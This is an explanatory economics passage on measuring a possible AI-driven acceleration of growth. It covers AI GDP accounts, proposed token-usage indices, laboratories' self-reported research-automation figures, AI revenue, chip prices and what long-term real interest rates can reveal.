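Training counts as investment because it produces models that the island will use later. Chips and buildings are also investment, but the island imports them, and imports are subtracted from GDP, so they add nothing on net. AI GDP therefore leaves out the construction boom that complicates ordinary GDP. It does include the rental value of the computing that the chips later perform.

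Most of the table follows from the estimate of $219 billion of computing in 2025, split equally between research and serving customers. Revenue is 1.5 times the cost of serving customers, based on data about AI companies' margins, and service labor is 10 percent of that cost. So AI GDP is about 1.2 times total computing spending, minus the cost of electricity and data-center staff.

Changing the assumptions gives these results for 2025:

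| Share of computing used for customers | Revenue per dollar of that computing | Research computing | AI GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | $1.50 | $110 billion | $251 billion |
| 50 percent | $1.20 | $110 billion | $218 billion |
| 50 percent | $2.00 | $110 billion | $306 billion |
| 30 percent | $1.50 | $153 billion | $233 billion |
| 70 percent | $1.50 | $66 billion | $268 billion |

The total changes fairly little with the split, but the amount of research more than doubles between the last row and the one above it. This sensitivity is the account's main limitation as a warning sign. A company whose AI had become very good at research might move computing from customers to its own researchers. With a fixed split, the account would not show this shift, and its revenue figure would keep pace with computing even if actual revenue were falling behind.

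The sources could also miss a sudden change. Korinek and McKelvey start from projections of electricity use made in 2024, so part of their 2025 estimate is a forecast. They check it against sales of AI chips, which imply that worldwide spending on AI computing rose by 291 percent in 2024 and 166 percent in 2025, compared with about 144 percent a year in their American figures. They consider the two methods consistent after allowing for the difference in coverage.

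The quality-adjusted version is even harder to interpret. At 2023 prices, AI GDP in 2025 would be $31.2 trillion, about as much as everything else the United States produces, but nobody would have bought that much AI at those prices. The current-dollar figures and the physical quantity of computing are more useful for detecting an acceleration because they depend less on the value assigned to benchmark scores. Korinek and McKelvey published their 2025 totals in May 2026. Some of their data are monthly or weekly, so an agency with access to actual electricity and chip records could update a similar account several times a year.

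### Proposals to count actual use

AI providers already count the tokens people use so that they can bill for them. *Counting AI* proposes combining these counts in a Generative AI Intensity Index, an idea from the policy group SeedAI. Providers would convert text, images and other output into a common unit and report anonymized totals by industry and region. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would set the rules, and surveys would help correct for what the counts leave out.

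Such an index could appear almost immediately, and it would measure how much people use AI as well as how many people use it. But tokens are a poor unit of work. Benchmark responses have been getting about 2.2 times longer each year, so if the number of tokens tripled in a year, the number of responses might rise by only 36 percent. The longer responses may be better, but a token count doesn't measure quality.

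Makridis and Brynjolfsson suggest that rising AI use in an industry would help to show that a rise in its productivity came from technology and not from weak demand. This would be useful evidence, but it has the same weakness as BEA's comparison of industries, since firms may buy more AI because they are thriving. They also argue that if the index showed heavy use while productivity stayed low, GDP might be missing the benefits. But AI might also have produced few benefits, and the index could not show which explanation was right.

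Finding each customer's industry would also be difficult. Goldschlag doubts that AI laboratories have the necessary information, because official industry codes apply to individual workplaces and a laboratory may know only the company that pays. He proposes that laboratories share customer records with the statistical agencies, which could match them confidentially to employment data. Economists could then compare firms that buy a lot of AI with similar firms that buy none. He also recommends asking about AI every year in the Annual Business Survey and adding AI questions to the surveys of households and job openings.

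Some of this has political support. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan calls for an AI Workforce Research Hub to bring the agencies' work together. The Economic Innovation Group points to two bills, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act from Senator Jim Banks and the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. The hub would study jobs, wages and adoption, so it would be more likely to detect an acceleration that had reached employers than one inside a laboratory. Detecting one inside a laboratory would require providers to report the tokens their own researchers use separately from those their customers use, a requirement the Brookings proposal does not include.

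### What laboratories report about their own research

The most direct evidence about a research-only acceleration comes from the companies that would experience it. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude "leads", under human supervision. The share was 26 percent in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic also found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress that it could attribute to AI.

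The two findings are compatible. Suppose people at the company do as much work as before, and AI leads enough additional work to make up 26 percent of the new total. Total work is then 1 / (1 − 0.26), or about 1.35 times what it was. AI would have to lead half of the work to double the total and 90 percent to raise it tenfold. The calculation leaves out AI's help with the other 74 percent, and including that help would raise the total. It also assumes that the work AI leads is as valuable as the rest. If AI mostly leads small experiments that nobody would otherwise have run, the true gain is smaller.

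The share could therefore rise for a long time before the pace changed much, and then a few more percentage points could make a large difference. An increase from 26 to 36 percent adds about 0.2 to the multiple, while an increase from 80 to 90 percent doubles it from five to ten.

Measuring the pace of a company's AI progress is harder, partly because new models arrive at irregular intervals. Progress also depends on computing power and staff, both of which have been growing. To attribute a doubling of the pace to AI, the company has to estimate how fast it would have progressed without AI, which it cannot observe.

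Even an accurate figure for today's pace would not show whether the acceleration will sustain itself. Suppose each new generation of AI makes research 1.3 times as fast, but the next generation takes 1.5 times as much research to build. If the first generation took 12 months, the next would take about 14 and the one after that 16. If the two numbers were reversed, the generations would take about 12, 10 and 9 months. AI speeds up research in both cases, so forecasting an explosion also requires knowing how quickly the problems get harder, which no index of automation measures.

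All of these figures are self-reported, which limits their reliability. Anthropic decided what counts as leading and used its own models to rate the work. A newer model might rate the same work differently, so part of a change in the index could come from the rater. Outsiders can't repeat the ratings because the records are confidential. A company might exaggerate its automation to impress investors or play it down to avoid regulation, and it can stop publishing at any time, perhaps when the figures become most interesting. One laboratory's index also doesn't measure automation at competitors that publish none.

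An outside evaluator with access to the records could remove some of these problems by rating a fixed sample of projects the same way each quarter. The ratings would still cover only one company, but economists would have more reason to believe a sudden rise in them.

### Revenue and the prices of inputs

Revenue is harder to exaggerate than a rating, at least for companies that publish audited accounts. It also shows that someone outside the company values the product. Carollo and colleagues find that AI has had only a small effect on total productivity so far, but they report that companies producing AI models now account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's gross output.

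The economic gain implied by a rise in AI companies' revenue depends on how much of the value of their services they keep. By Korinek and McKelvey's estimates, revenue rose by about $97 billion in 2025, or 0.3 percent of GDP. If the companies kept all the value, customers gained nothing beyond what they paid for. If they kept a third, the added services were worth about $290 billion, or 0.9 percent of GDP, nearly as much as a moderate acceleration adds in a year. Nobody has measured this share. Some of the spending was also on experiments that customers will abandon, and some replaced spending on other software.

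Payment records show AI adoption quickly, but they do not cover a representative sample of businesses. Ramp, which manages business expenses, found that 48 percent of its customers were paying for AI in February 2026, compared with the Census Bureau's figure of 18 percent for all businesses. Goldschlag warns that Ramp's index cannot show the national trend unless it is reweighted.

Chip prices could signal an acceleration before revenue does, since companies must buy computing before they can sell or use it. A note from the Federal Reserve (2026) uses South Korea's semiconductor export prices as a proxy for the cost of memory, because Samsung and SK Hynix make about 70 percent of the world's DRAM, the most common type of memory chip. Carollo and colleagues find that the prices of memory and other data center inputs have already risen. A further jump would show that demand had exceeded supply,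 but a factory closure could also cause one, and sellers don't know whether buyers will use the chips to run experiments or to serve customers.

### Real interest rates

Interest rates could in theory move before an acceleration starts. People who expect to be much richer in the future have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so lenders can demand more. A standard formula for the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, is

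r = ρ + γg

Here ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption per person, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. With ρ at 1 percent and γ at 1, growth of 2 percent implies a real rate of 3 percent, and growth of 19 percent implies 20 percent. Investors who were sure that explosive growth was coming would not lend for 30 years at 3 percent. If long-term real rates are low, the argument goes, investors do not expect explosive growth.

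The argument is much weaker when investors are unsure whether explosive growth will come. Suppose it might begin in 10 years and last for 20. By the end, people would be about 22 times as rich as with 2 percent growth, so with γ at 1, a dollar would be worth 1/22 as much to them. If investors think there is a 10 percent chance of this, a bond that pays once, in 30 years, is worth 0.9 + 0.1/22, or about 90 percent of its normal value. That adds only a third of a percentage point to its annual yield.

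| Chance of explosive growth | Addition to the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.3 point |
| 25 percent | 0.9 point |
| 50 percent | 2.2 points |
| 100 percent | About 10 points |

Long-term real rates often move by a third of a percentage point for other reasons, such as changes in government borrowing or central-bank policy. Normal rates are therefore good evidence that investors do not consider explosive growth certain, but only weak evidence that they have ruled it out.

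High rates would be ambiguous too. An investor who thought AI had a 10 percent chance of killing everyone within 30 years would also have less reason to save, and the effect on the bond would be almost the same. Korinek and McKelvey expect AI investment to raise the natural rate of interest, the real rate that keeps the economy in balance, as data centers compete with other projects for electricity, capital and skilled workers. That could happen even if the investment turned out to be a mistake.

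Other effects could push rates down. Workers who expected AI to take their jobs might save more, and if most of the gains went to a few owners, the typical saver would not expect to be richer. The formula treats everyone as one person with an average income, so it leaves out both possibilities.

The signal also depends on what investors know. If a laboratory kept a research breakthrough secret, bond prices would not reflect it. Even investors who heard about it might not bet on higher interest rates, since they could lose money for years before the rest of the market agreed with them.
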